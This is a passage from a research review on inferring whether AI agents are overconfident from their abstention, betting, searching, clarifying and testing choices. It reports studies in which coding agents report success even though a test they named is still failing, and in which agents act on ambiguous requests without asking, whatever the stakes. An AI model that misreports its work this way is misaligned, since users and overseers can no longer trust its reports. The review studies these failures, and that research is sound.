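With the threshold at 75%, the models abstained on 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than 1 percentage point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less often at 90% than at 50%.

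A researcher who inferred beliefs from these choices would reach opposite conclusions from the two prompts. At the 75% threshold, OLMo 2 7B answered 94% of the questions without the extra line and 6% with it. The 94% looks like overconfidence, since none of the models was right more than 61% of the time when forced to answer. The caution was no better justified. At a 50% threshold with the line, the models answered only 7% of the questions. If they had followed a corrected estimate of their chances of being right, they would have answered 46% and been right on 71% of those.

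Moon also told the models the probability that their answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.04. The average rose to 0.18 when the prompt gave only the numbers, without the question and answer, which fits Wu's finding that models handle bare gambles better. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, responded much more to the threshold when they knew the probability, but barely changed how often they abstained on their own answers.

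All of Moon's models had 32 billion parameters or fewer, and stronger models may respond more to the stakes. Moon reports that four frontier models in a case study by Kalai and colleagues did abstain more as the threshold rose. But they still abstained too little, and at the 75% and 90% thresholds all four scored worse than they would have by always abstaining. In another experiment that Moon describes, GPT-4o abstained too much, skipping 47% of questions when the instructed threshold was only 10%.

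A program can apply the threshold instead, but Moon's results show that its success depends on having good probabilities. The program used the probability a model gave to its own answer being correct. When Moon first corrected these probabilities using questions from the same sources, the program clearly beat the models' own decisions at a 50% threshold, but its advantage at 75% was too small to be sure of. At the 75% threshold, the program did worse than always abstaining when it used uncorrected probabilities. It also did worse when the probabilities were corrected on one set of trivia questions and then applied to another set about less popular subjects.

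### Why the contract and penalty experiments disagree

Barkan and colleagues found that decisions followed stated confidence, while Wang and colleagues found that they did not. These results conflict less than they seem to, because an agent that takes a risk whenever it states at least 70% confidence, regardless of the stakes, could produce both. In Barkan's contract experiment, a 70% cutoff would reproduce all its decisions, and it would appear rational and somewhat risk-averse under the fitted utility function. In RiskEval, its decisions would appear consistent with its stated confidence at low penalties but badly inconsistent at high ones, where it should require at least 91%. Barkan's design could not detect this failure to adjust because the stakes never changed. Barkan and colleagues also fitted the cutoff to each model's behavior, while Wang and colleagues calculated it from the scoring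 rule.

A fixed cutoff does not explain all of these results, though. GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged 51% on Humanity's Last Exam and it kept answering, whereas several of the models in Barkan's study learned to turn down about half of their contracts. Something in the contract design seems to have made models more likely to decline.

One difference is that Barkan's models had to say YES or NO before they did any work. In RiskEval, the prompt asked for the model's best answer and mentioned abstaining only as part of the scoring, so a model could comply without separately deciding whether to answer. The other two studies make this a plausible explanation. Moon found that naming abstention as one of two permitted replies had a large effect, and Wu and colleagues found that models decided better when they made the decision in a separate call.

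The two studies also differed in feedback. Barkan's models saw their failures and running losses, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted fewer contracts as these accumulated. This helps explain why it declined so many contracts, but it cannot explain why its decisions fitted a cutoff. The instruction to decline risky contracts seems less important, since a similar instruction had no effect in RiskEval. The studies also used mostly different models, and coding tasks may differ from exam questions in ways nobody has tested.

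In a simple experiment, researchers could offer the same models the same contracts at penalties of $1, $4 and $9, asking them to decide before starting in one version and after reaching a solution in the other. They could also estimate each model's cutoff, the confidence at which it is equally likely to answer or abstain, at each penalty. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows how to do this by fitting a curve that predicts abstention from confidence and question difficulty. If the cutoff rises with the penalty, the model is taking the stakes into account, even if it gives them too little weight.

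### The size of a bet

The amount an agent chooses to bet might show how confident it is, and not just whether its confidence is above a threshold. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) tried this in a small pilot study. Grok 4, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max predicted whether six other models had correctly answered each of 100 mathematics and logic questions. The predictors started with a million units of an invented currency and bet between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction, at even odds.

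| Stake | Number of bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 74% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89% |
| Over 40,000 | 170 | 99% |

Larger bets were more often right, and only two of the 170 largest were wrong. The models were right 81.5% of the time when they bet and 79.1% when they predicted without betting, a difference that could be due to chance.

The 5,400 bets provide less evidence than they appear to, because they come from three models that each went through the same 600 predictions three times, in sessions Todasco ran by hand. Some of the predictions were also very easy, because four of the six models being judged got at least 90% of the questions right.

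The rules of the game may also have produced part of the pattern. Each run had four rounds of 150 bets, and a model could not bet more in total in a round than the money it had. This limited the average stake to about 6,700 in the first round. By the last round, the models had 4.3 million on average and could stake over 28,000 per bet. They had also seen which models tended to fail, and their accuracy had risen from 75% to 87%. The models could therefore afford larger bets when they were most accurate. This can't explain accuracy of 99%, but comparing large and small bets within the same round would give a fairer estimate.

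Even a perfect relationship between stake and accuracy would show good discrimination but not whether the agent was overconfident. To infer a probability from a stake, a researcher has to know the bettor's goal. At even odds, an agent that wants the highest average winnings should stake as much as it can on any prediction with a better than 50% chance of being right, starting with the most likely ones if its money is limited. An agent that wants its money to grow as fast as possible over many rounds should stake a fraction 2*p* − 1 of its money on a single bet, where *p* is the probability of winning, so it should stake 20% when *p* is 60%.

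Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, discuss the same problem in a standard betting scheme that pays forecasters for outperforming each other. A rational forecaster in that scheme bets either nothing or the maximum. They solve it by charging more for larger bets. If a forecaster expects to beat the others by *A* and stakes *w*, its expected payoff is

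*w*(*A* − *cw*),

where *c* sets the size of the charge. The best stake is *A*/(2*c*), so a forecaster that expects twice the advantage should bet twice as much. With a rule like this, the stake would have a definite meaning, at least for an agent that wants the payoff and doesn't mind risk.

Todasco's models bet on other models' answers, so their bets could not show whether they overestimated themselves. It would be easy to adapt the game so that each agent bets on its own answers before seeing the results.

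### Irrelevant images and risky choices

All of these inferences assume that a choice depends on the agent's beliefs and on what it stands to gain or lose. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, found that an unrelated picture could also change it. Eight OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, repeatedly chose between a bond that paid $3 and a stock that gained or lost $10. A good stock gained 75% of the time and a bad one 25% of the time. The models did not know which kind they had, but they had six rounds to learn and saw the result of each.

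In this design, both the belief and the choice have a correct answer. After *n* rounds with *k* gains, the chance *p* that the stock is good is 1/(1 + 3^(*n* − 2*k*)). It starts at 50%, rises to 75% after one gain and reaches 90% after two in a row. The stock earns 10*p* − 5 dollars on average, and a model maximizing its average payoff should buy it only when *p* is above 80%, so it should buy after two straight gains but not after just one.

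Before each choice, the model saw a picture and described what the picture brought to mind. The pictures ranged from happy scenes, such as a successful marriage proposal, to a murder scene, and the model was told they had nothing to do with the investment. Zheng used volunteers' ratings to sort the pictures into ten groups, from most negative to most positive. Each step up the scale raised the chance of choosing the stock by 1.68 percentage points, or 16.8 points over ten steps by Zheng's calculation. The models bought the stock less than 40% of the time after the most negative pictures and about 52% of the time after the most positive.

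The models' stated probabilities changed by only about 0.03 points per step and on average stayed close to the correct figure. Someone who inferred beliefs from the choices alone would have concluded that a cheerful picture made the models more optimistic about the stock.

After every kind of picture, the models bought the stock more often than their stated probabilities justified, and a large gap remained when Zheng removed the pictures. The gap also persisted when the assets had neutral names and when the models were told to base their choice only on the stated probability. The models may have overestimated the stock in a way their stated probabilities didn't show, but a taste for risk would produce the same choices. The contract and portfolio experiments found risk aversion instead, so a model's attitude to risk may depend on the task.

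Training had a larger effect than the pictures. Zheng fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on invented financial news and found that it bought the stock 59% of the time after training on good news and 34% after bad news. After training on invented restaurant reviews, it bought the stock 51% of the time if the reviews were positive and 42% if they were negative. A developer could therefore unintentionally make an agent more willing to take risks by training it on text about something else.

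The pictures did not change the probabilities that the models stated at the end of each round, but they might have made the models briefly more optimistic. By the time Zheng asked, the models had made their choice and seen the result, so the effect could have worn off. When Zheng instead asked for the probabilities right after the picture, the pictures had a small but significant effect on the answers. The choices still changed much more than those answers did, so a brief change in belief is probably not the whole explanation. The pictures also had a weaker effect on the GPT-5 models, whose choices followed their stated probabilities more closely.

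## Acting without searching, asking or checking

The contracts and bets described so far let a model accept a risk or decline it. Agents can usually also improve their chances before they commit, by searching the web, asking the user what a request means or testing their own code. An agent may skip an easy check because it is already sure of its answer, so skipping can be a sign of overconfidence. To interpret a skipped check, a researcher has to know how much the check would have helped.

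### The value of information

The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before deciding. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the standard definition to agents that can ask questions. Let *V*(*b*) be the expected payoff of the best action under the agent's current belief *b*. A question *q* has several possible answers *y*, and each would change the belief to some *b*ᵧ. The value of asking is

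VoI(*q*) = Σ *p*(*y*)*V*(*b*ᵧ) − *V*(*b*),

and the agent should ask if this exceeds the cost of the question. In the economic model of *Modeling information acquisition* (2025), all of the value comes from the chance to fit one's action to what one learns. Information that could not change the agent's action is therefore worth nothing, however unsure the agent is.

Suppose an agent gains 1 point for a right answer and loses 1 for a wrong one, and can look up the right answer by giving up 0.1 points. If it believes its own answer has a chance *p* of being right, it should expect to score *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 by answering immediately. With the lookup, it would score 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Skipping the lookup is reasonable only if 2*p* − 1 is at least 0.9, so *p* must be at least 95%.

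An agent that always skips the lookup and is right 70% of the time earns 0.4 points per question, when it could have earned 0.9 by looking up the answers. Its choices imply that it is at least 95% sure of each answer, which is at least 25 percentage points above its accuracy. As in the answer-or-abstain example, variation between questions cannot explain the gap, because a calibrated agent with the same accuracy would be at least 95% sure on at most 74% of the questions, and this agent skips the lookup on all of them.

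The same confidence can justify skipping a check in one task but not in another. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash play guessing games in which identifying an animal was worth 1 point and diagnosing a disease was worth 10. If a wrong guess scores zero, an agent that is 80% sure of its answer would gain an average of 0.2 points by becoming certain of the animal and 2 points by becoming certain of the disease. If a check that settles the answer deducts 0.5 points, the agent should check only the disease. A rule that calculated this gain for each question matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, including confidence thresholds, in 18 of 20 combinations of task and deduction.

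### Other reasons to skip a lookup

The agent in the example may know that it is right only 70% of the time and still skip the lookup because it distrusts the tool. On a yes-or-no question, a lookup that is right with probability *r* is worth using only if *r* exceeds *p* by more than 0.05, so an agent that thinks the lookup is right 75% of the time or less has no reason to use it. The agent may also overestimate the penalty for a lookup. A perfect lookup is worth 0.6 points to an agent with a 70% chance of being right, so a perceived penalty above 0.6 would justify skipping it. When the information has to come from a person, reluctance to bother them can act as a penalty too. Training may also have rewarded the agent for finishing in few steps.

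Each explanation predicts a response to a different change in the task.

| Why the agent skips the lookup | Change to the task | Response that supports the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Tell it that it gets 70% of similar questions right | Starts using the lookup |
| Distrust of the tool | Show it that the tool has always been right | Starts using the lookup |
| Overestimating the cost | Let it pay 0.1 to turn a bet with a known 70% chance into a sure win | Declines to pay |
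| Not wanting to bother the user | Put the user's information in a database, at the same price | Starts using the lookup |
| Training to finish quickly | Make answering take as many steps as looking it up | Starts using the lookup |

An agent that always answers out of habit may not respond to any of these changes. A researcher could detect the habit by asking for something the agent cannot know without looking it up, such as a number drawn at random a moment ago. If the agent guesses even though it trusts the tool and the lookup is free, confidence is probably not the reason.

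### Searching and buying evidence

Web searches are less reliable than the lookup in the example, so the gain from searching can be small even when the agent is likely to be wrong. In *SearchHorizonBench*, Ning, Li and Kong (2026) measured this gain directly by saving an agent's history at a point where it could either answer or search, then running the agent from there several times with each choice. Their main agents used two DeepSeek models. On a question about the birthplace of the poet Leonard Nathan, the agent was right in one of four runs without searching and in all four when it searched.

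Searching helped much less on most questions. On a set of 400, allowing searches raised the success rate from 69.4% to 73.6% and the average number of tokens from 1,069 to 6,829. The researchers' reference price for 1,000 tokens was 0.5% of the value of a right answer. At that price, the extra tokens cost the equivalent of about 2.9 percentage points of success, less than the 4.2-point gain. At double the price, they would have cost more than the gain was worth, and an agent that never searched would have done better than one that always did.

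The gain from searching also varied widely between questions, with a standard deviation of 21 points on a larger set of 1,632, and it was hard to predict. Statistical corrections made a model's forecasts of success much more accurate, but the corrected forecasts explained less than 2% of the variation in the gain. The uncorrected forecasts of the gain were worse than assuming the same gain for every question. An agent that skips a useful search may therefore be judging its own answer correctly but misjudging how much the search would help.

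Dolan's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (2026) describes a simpler game, in which Manuel Cherep and colleagues had 14 models, from GPT-3.5 to the GPT-5 family, choose between baskets of hidden prizes. The models lost points for each prize they revealed. Some chose a basket without revealing any, while others gave up many points to reveal entire rows or columns.

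The models had no prior knowledge of the prizes to be overconfident about when they chose without looking. Several of them accepted a preselected basket 99% to 100% of the time, compared with 88% for people, which suggests that they tend to take whatever is offered. In some trials, the models earned about as many points as people did, so their scores alone would not have revealed how they searched. Models that used extended reasoning behaved more like people.

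### Why excessive searching need not show low confidence

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives strong evidence against treating extra searches as a sign of doubt, even if skipping a search can indicate confidence. The researchers gave seven agents a search tool that could fail without warning and return paragraphs about unrelated subjects. In a separate copy of the conversation, they asked whether each result was useful. The agents called the failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time, but most kept searching. Even after five useless results in a row, five of the seven answered on at most 7% of the questions.

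Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and chose to answer only one. When the researchers made it answer, it was right on 114. It often had enough information to answer correctly, so its searches were a poor guide to how likely it was to be right.

The researchers also asked some of the agents to estimate their probability of success if they answered immediately and if they continued. Llama 3.1 8B's estimates favored answering at 595 decision points, but it answered at only 32 of them. Qwen2.5-7B answered at 267 of the 2,443 points where its estimates favored answering. Both models therefore had a large action–belief gap.

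The original prompt did not mention that the agent had only eight actions or that leaving a question unanswered counted as wrong, so continuing without answering could have been reasonable. But when the researchers added both facts, the small open models mostly waited until the eighth action to answer. With 16 actions, they waited until the sixteenth. Deducting 0.05 points per search, when a right answer was worth 1 point, did not stop them from waiting until the last action.

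Training can change how much evidence an agent gathers without changing what it chooses. In an example from *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026), a model could spend points to inspect any of 14 options before choosing one. Before training, it found the best option early but still inspected all 14, spending 134 points and finishing with a net loss of 41. After training, it stopped after eight inspections, spent 27 points, chose the same option and finished with a net gain of 66. In another game, the untrained model spent most of its budget before learning what the items were worth, while the trained one inspected every item first. The researchers picked these examples to illustrate the effect, but the examples show why fewer inspections alone do not mean higher confidence.

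### Asking the user to clarify

Sometimes only the user has the missing information. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 69 routine jobs, such as deleting an old branch of a code repository. Each request had 32 versions, which varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the target, and whether a mistake would affect a contained system or a shared one. The agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini or DeepSeek-v4.

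How often agents asked a question ranged from 1.7% of runs with DeepSeek-v4 to 44.5% with Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code. Agents asked more often when the target was unclear, but the stakes made almost no difference, with agents acting in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones. The share of actions that were correct and stayed within bounds fell from 68% when the request named the target exactly to 9% when it was vaguest.

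An agent might behave this way because it ignores the stakes, or because it is almost certain it has found the right target and so has little reason to ask, even when a mistake would be serious. With a 9% success rate, that certainty would be extreme overconfidence. However, Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in its maker's own program, Codex, and in 10.5% of runs in another program, OpenCode. The requests were the same, so a change in the model's confidence probably doesn't explain the difference. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model a more obvious way to ask. The agents also worked without anyone approving their commands, so some may have assumed that nobody was there to answer.

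*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents ask about the facts that matter. In each of its 43 planning problems, a simulated operator knew facts missing from the agent's records. In one, the agent planned rides for two vehicles. Only the operator knew that vehicle 1 had to return by 10:00 and vehicle 2 by 10:40. Only vehicle 1's deadline changed the best plan.

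An optimization program calculated the value of each fact. For every possible plan, it took the larger of two losses, one if the fact was true and one if it was false. The lowest of these figures across all plans was the fact's value, which is zero if the same plan is best either way. The calculation uses the worst case instead of the average, so the researchers did not need to know what the agent believed. The value does depend on what else the agent knows. Vehicle 1's deadline had a value of 0.353 to an agent that knew only the records, but 0.007 to one that had learned all the other facts.

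There was no penalty for asking questions, but the operator would send at most 15 messages and would not answer general questions such as "any other constraints?" The agents knew that their first plan would count. The table shows the scores for those first plans, from 0 for the best possible plan to 1 for a plan that could not work.

| Model | Questions per task | First plans that could not work | Average loss | Average loss when given every fact |
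|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

The models could solve most of the problems once they had the facts, so missing information caused most of the loss. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost nothing, even though models lost no points for asking. Judged by the number of questions, it would look the most overconfident and GPT-6.1 Sol the most cautious. But the three models that asked regularly learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of similar facts that didn't matter. On the 17 larger problems, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and still learned only 37% of the useful facts. It seems to have struggled there to work out what it needed to know, which is different from overestimating its plan. Tang and colleagues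 could have distinguished these problems by asking each model how likely its plan was to work.

Other researchers have also found that the number of questions is a poor measure. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained to ask about software tasks did as well as GPT-5 while asking an average of 3.0 questions to GPT-5's 5.1, and extra questions often brought no improvement. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models guided by prompting alone either asked about every request, which takes no more account of uncertainty than never asking, or asked questions too vague to help.

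A more informative test compares requests where the agent needs to ask a question with similar requests where it does not. *CLEAT* (2026) scores agents on both kinds and reports that methods that ask about equally often can differ substantially in how well they judge when to ask. *AgentAbstain* (2026) also pairs tasks in which an agent should act with versions in which it should not.

A researcher can also look at what an agent does instead of asking. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) separates responses that ask a question, those that state an assumption and proceed, and those that show no sign of noticing the ambiguity. An agent that states its assumption recognizes that it might be wrong, and may have judged that the user would prefer a quick answer. One that shows no sign of noticing the ambiguity is more likely to be overconfident, though it may have noticed without mentioning it.

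### Asking the user or checking the world

An agent that doesn't ask the user may be looking for the answer elsewhere. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 19,022 steps from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. In 89% of them, the missing information was about the world, such as a booking record or an airline's rules, and the agent could look it up. In the other 11%, only the user knew it. If a customer wants a "later" flight, the agent should ask what "later" means but look up the ticket number.

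Their method for choosing between the two has the model propose several interpretations of the user's goal and estimate the probability of each possible next action under each one. The method then splits the total uncertainty about the next action, measured as entropy, into the part that comes from not knowing which interpretation is right and the part that remains once the interpretation is fixed. If the first part is large, the agent asks the user. If only the second is large, it checks the records. Otherwise, it acts.

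Suppose a customer's "later" could mean later that day or later that week. If the agent thinks the two meanings are equally likely and each points to a different flight, all of its uncertainty (one bit) is about the customer, so it should ask. If both meanings leave it split evenly between the same two flights because it hasn't checked which has seats, the one bit is about the world, and asking the customer would not help. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, this method had a higher average success rate (28%) than earlier methods and used about two fewer steps per task.

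A low rate of asking suggests overconfidence only when the user has the answer. An agent that reads the booking record instead of asking the user for the ticket number is still checking. An agent that runs ten searches to find out what the user meant may have recognized its uncertainty, even though it should have asked the user.

### Testing work before submitting

Coding agents could also reveal overconfidence by submitting work without testing it, but current ones rarely do. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, sequences of 20 programming requests. Each request built on the code from the previous one, and hidden tests checked the result. In earlier runs with five models, they compared 300 submissions that failed these tests with 300 that passed.

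| What the agent did before submitting | Failed submissions | Accepted submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Ran tests | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Ran the project's own test suite | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| Saw a test fail | 76.7% | 62.3% |
| Had its last test run pass | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Had its last run pass and reported success | 61.3% | 49.7% |

Whether an agent ran tests barely predicts whether its work was right. Most of the behaviors were slightly more common before failures, probably because harder requests lead to both more testing and more mistakes.

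A passing test is weak evidence when the test rests on the same mistaken assumption as the code. In one case, GPT-5.6 added three commands to a project and later had to make them work in combination. It decided that "there was no earlier decorator contract to preserve", tested only the combined form and reported that everything passed. But the previous request had asked for commands that worked on their own, and two of them no longer did.

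Code that passes well-chosen tests still has a considerable chance of being wrong. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined the first passing test in 893 runs of Qwen3.6-27B. The agent's patch was right 72% of the time when it had run the test file or module that contained the hidden tests, and 60% of the time when it had run other tests from the project. An agent that becomes 95% sure after its tests pass would be overconfident in either case. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in engineering simulations, where some agents wrote code that passed their own checks but failed an independent evaluation.

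But an agent can submit wrong work without being overconfident. Across all ten models, about 9% of the requests in Cuadron and Gupta's main experiment introduced a new failure. An agent that gave each submission a 91% chance of being right would have been well calibrated on average, and might reasonably have submitted them all. The agents also didn't know that later requests would build on their code, which made an undetected mistake more harmful than it appeared. On average, they completed only 51% of the sequences.

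More self-review would probably not have helped much. When the models reviewed finished code, their verdicts were right 53% of the time. Some accepted most of the wrong code, while the three GPT models rejected roughly half of the correct code. One outside message that verification had failed, followed by one chance to repair the work, raised the share of completed sequences to 59%. An agent with an accurate estimate of its reviewing ability would have good reason to skip self-review and seek an outside check.

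Misplaced confidence is clearest when an agent has a warning and disregards it. In at least 43 of the 300 failed submissions, the agent's own output named a test that later failed in the hidden checks, and that test was still failing when the agent last mentioned it. *FeatureArc* (2026) provides a way to classify such cases by recording whether the agent's checks covered what the user had asked for, whether the agent stopped after a success or dismissed a failure, and whether it had evidence that the failure was unrelated to its work. These details are more useful than a count of tests, though an agent may still dismiss a failure out of a habit of finishing rather than overconfidence.

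### Tools can raise or lower confidence

Checking also changes what an agent believes. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng et al., 2026) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-3B. One answered from memory, one was told in its prompt how to use a tool, and one was trained with reinforcement learning to use the tool well. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a code interpreter for mathematics. The table shows the average stated confidence on questions that all three versions got wrong, so lower is better.

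| Questions | Tool | From memory | Prompted to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| MATH-500 | Code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Searching made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. Faulty code often produces an error message, whereas a search engine nearly always returns something, relevant or not. They suggest that the model treats searching as "due diligence" and mistakes passages for evidence when they merely share words with the question.

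This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. The search questions were about facts and the code questions about mathematics, so the subject may account for part of the difference. Confidence on the mathematics questions started at 97%, so it had little room to rise. Prompting the model to use code also lowered its accuracy on all three mathematics sets, including from 63% to 49% on MATH-500, so trouble with the tool may explain some of its lost confidence. Even 87% confidence is very high for answers that were all wrong. The comparison used one small model from 2024, and Xuan and colleagues say it is unclear how the effect changes with model size.

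The feedback explanation also suggests that it matters whether a check can reveal a mistake. Tests based on the agent's mistaken assumption will pass, and may reassure the agent much as an irrelevant search result would.

Searching can affect choices as well as stated confidence. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including o4-mini and Kimi K2, on answerable questions and on questions with no definite answer, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Access to search raised the models' average accuracy on the answerable questions from 56% to 69%, but the share of the other questions that they correctly declined to answer fell from 55% to 48%. o4-mini declined less often the more searches it could make.

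Counting searches as caution can make an overconfident agent look cautious. The agent may search because it is unsure, find nothing useful and become more certain of a wrong answer. In Xuan's study, the version trained to search was the most confident in its mistakes. Training can also reduce this effect. A reward for accurate confidence cut that version's expected calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.70 to 0.29 without reducing its accuracy.

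A better measure would record the agent's confidence before and after each search and compare the change with what the search found. Researchers could also replace the search results with irrelevant text, as Zhang and colleagues did. If the agent's confidence still rose, the act of searching would be raising it, and the search should not count as a sign of caution.

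## Committing too early and persisting too long

An agent that searches or runs tests must also decide when to stop. An overconfident agent may overrate the answer it has reached and commit to it too soon, when one more test would have shown it was wrong. It may also waste effort on a plan that will not work because it overrates the plan's chances.

### When to stop gathering evidence

Suppose a bug is in one of two files, and an agent starts out thinking each is equally likely. Every test it runs points to one of the files and is right 70% of the time, independently of the other tests. The agent stops as soon as it is at least 90% sure.

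If each test is right with probability *r*, and one file is ahead by *k* tests, the odds that the bug is in that file are (*r*/(1 − *r*))ᵏ to 1. Only the lead matters, so four tests against one are as convincing as three against none. If *r* is 0.7, each extra test in the lead should multiply the odds by 7/3, but an agent that thinks *r* is 0.9 multiplies them by 9.

| Net lead | Actual chance of being right | Agent's belief |
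|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 90% |
| 2 | 84% | 98.8% |
| 3 | 93% | 99.9% |

The agent therefore stops after its first test, when it is 90% sure but has a 70% chance of being right. A correct reasoner with the same 90% rule would keep testing until one file leads by three test results. That takes 6.4 tests on average and finds the right file 93% of the time.

A researcher who sees only the early stop cannot tell whether the agent overrates its tests or is content to commit at 70%. Knowing the penalty for each test helps, but it can leave two opposite explanations. Suppose the agent earns 1 point for finding the right file and loses 0.02 points for each test. If it wants the highest average score, it should stop after one test if it thinks tests are right more than about 98% of the time. It should also stop after one if it thinks they are right only 52% to 56% of the time, because further tests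 would teach it too little to justify the penalty. Only the first belief is overconfident, and asking the agent how reliable the tests are would show which belief it holds.

With the same costs, an overconfident agent will not always stop at the first opportunity. A correct reasoner should wait for a lead of three. An agent that thinks the tests are 90% reliable should wait for a lead of two, because a second test seems informative enough to justify its cost. When it stopped, it would be 98.8% sure of its answer but right only 84% of the time.

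Fernandez, Mayskaya and Nikandrova (2024), in *Imposing commitment to rein in overconfidence in learning*, analyze this problem for a learner who receives a continuous stream of evidence, overrates its precision and never notices the mistake. They separate three effects. The learner expects further evidence to teach it more than it will, which encourages it to continue. The learner also thinks it has already learned more than it has, which encourages it to stop. The third effect, which they call oversensitivity, arises only when the learner can stop at any time. The learner mistakes random swings in the evidence for strong signals, so it stops sooner than it had planned.

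An employer who cares only about accuracy should let a rational learner stop whenever it likes. But Fernandez and colleagues show that a sufficiently overconfident learner does better if it has to fix the length of its search in advance. For AI agents, that would mean setting the number of searches or tests before work begins. Whether this would help depends on whether agents misjudge evidence the way the model assumes.

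### Buying before the facts are in

Shopping agents make a similar mistake when an important fact appears late. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated online marketplaces where exactly one product was best for each request. In one experiment, the search results showed the true price of a product's basic version, but the price of the version the user needed appeared only on the product page. GPT-5.6-Terra, at low reasoning effort, made the wrong purchase in 35 of 60 attempts, and all 35 were of the product with the delayed price. The accuracy of the stronger GPT-5.6-Sol, also at low effort, fell from 100% to 83%.

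Li and colleagues also identified 23 attempts, across several models and conditions, in which the agent found the best product but ruled it out after misreading, forgetting or misjudging a fact. Most often it confused the list price with the full price. These attempts came from 19 combinations of model, task and condition. In 13 of those combinations the model succeeded on another attempt, so inability is not the whole explanation. Overconfidence may not fully explain the failures either, because even a cautious agent has no reason to check a price if it does not notice that the price could change.

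Agents also stopped early in a much larger store, with 2,112 products on 88 pages. GPT-5.6-Sol, now at high reasoning effort, bought the best product in 90% of attempts when the store did nothing to steer it. When the store used sponsored placement, biased ranking and other sales techniques, the agent failed in all 50 attempts, stopping on the first page each time. Stopping there is sensible if the first results are a fair sample of the store, but an agent that assumes this in a biased store overrates its evidence, much like the agent that thinks its tests are 90% reliable when they are 70% reliable.

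Li and colleagues gave the agent an optional tool for checking, before it bought anything, whether its search was complete and whether a missing fact could change the choice. In the large store, the tool alone raised the success rate from zero to 67%. Adding a fixed written record of what the user wanted raised it to 80%, while putting similar advice in the prompt produced a rate of only 13%. The agent could evidently find the best product when it had to justify stopping. This fits either overconfidence about the search or a habit of buying the first acceptable product. Asking the agent, just before it paid, how likely the product was to be the best one would help distinguish the two.

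### Forecasting the unpredictable

Some questions have no useful evidence to gather, so an agent should stop immediately. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked 12 models whether a share would close higher in ten trading days, which is nearly a coin flip. A model could give its best forecast as a probability, search the web, or decline because nobody could reliably know. The 40 cases were split evenly between rises and falls, and all came after the models' training data ended.

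The models gave a forecast 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, 14.8% when they also saw two prices, and 54.0% when they saw a professional-looking panel of technical indicators. With the same panel from a different company, the rate fell to 3.5%. The probabilities in the forecasts hardly changed: on average, they were 4.7 points away from 50% without any data and 7.7 points with the full panel.

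As in Zheng's experiment with pictures, the models' choices changed much more than their stated probabilities. Aggarwal counted any forecast as a commitment, even one of 52%. Counting only forecasts at least 15 points from 50% cuts the full-panel rate from 54.0% to 7.5%. A calibrated agent could reasonably give a forecast near 50%, and the prompt set no penalty for doing so. The 54.0% rate is therefore weak evidence of overconfidence.

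With the full panel, the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.281, worse than the 0.250 from always saying 50%. However, the models agreed with one another 90% of the time, so a few unusual weeks in the market could have produced much of that result.

Aggarwal then used 24 new cases to test whether the panel's accuracy mattered. The models gave a forecast 24.5% of the time with a short panel of prices and two indicators, 37.6% with a full panel of real data, and 36.8% with a full panel in which every figure came from the wrong date. Aggarwal concludes that agents respond to how authoritative the panel looks. But the models had no way to detect the false figures, and a mistaken belief that such indicators predict prices would also lead them to treat the two full panels alike.

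The averages hide large differences between models. Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 account for most of the increase. Sonnet's rate rose from 4% on the short panel to 63% on the full one. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4 31B gave a forecast almost every time, whatever they saw, which looks like a habit of answering. Four models never gave a forecast, but most replies from one of them, Qwen3.7-plus, were unreadable.

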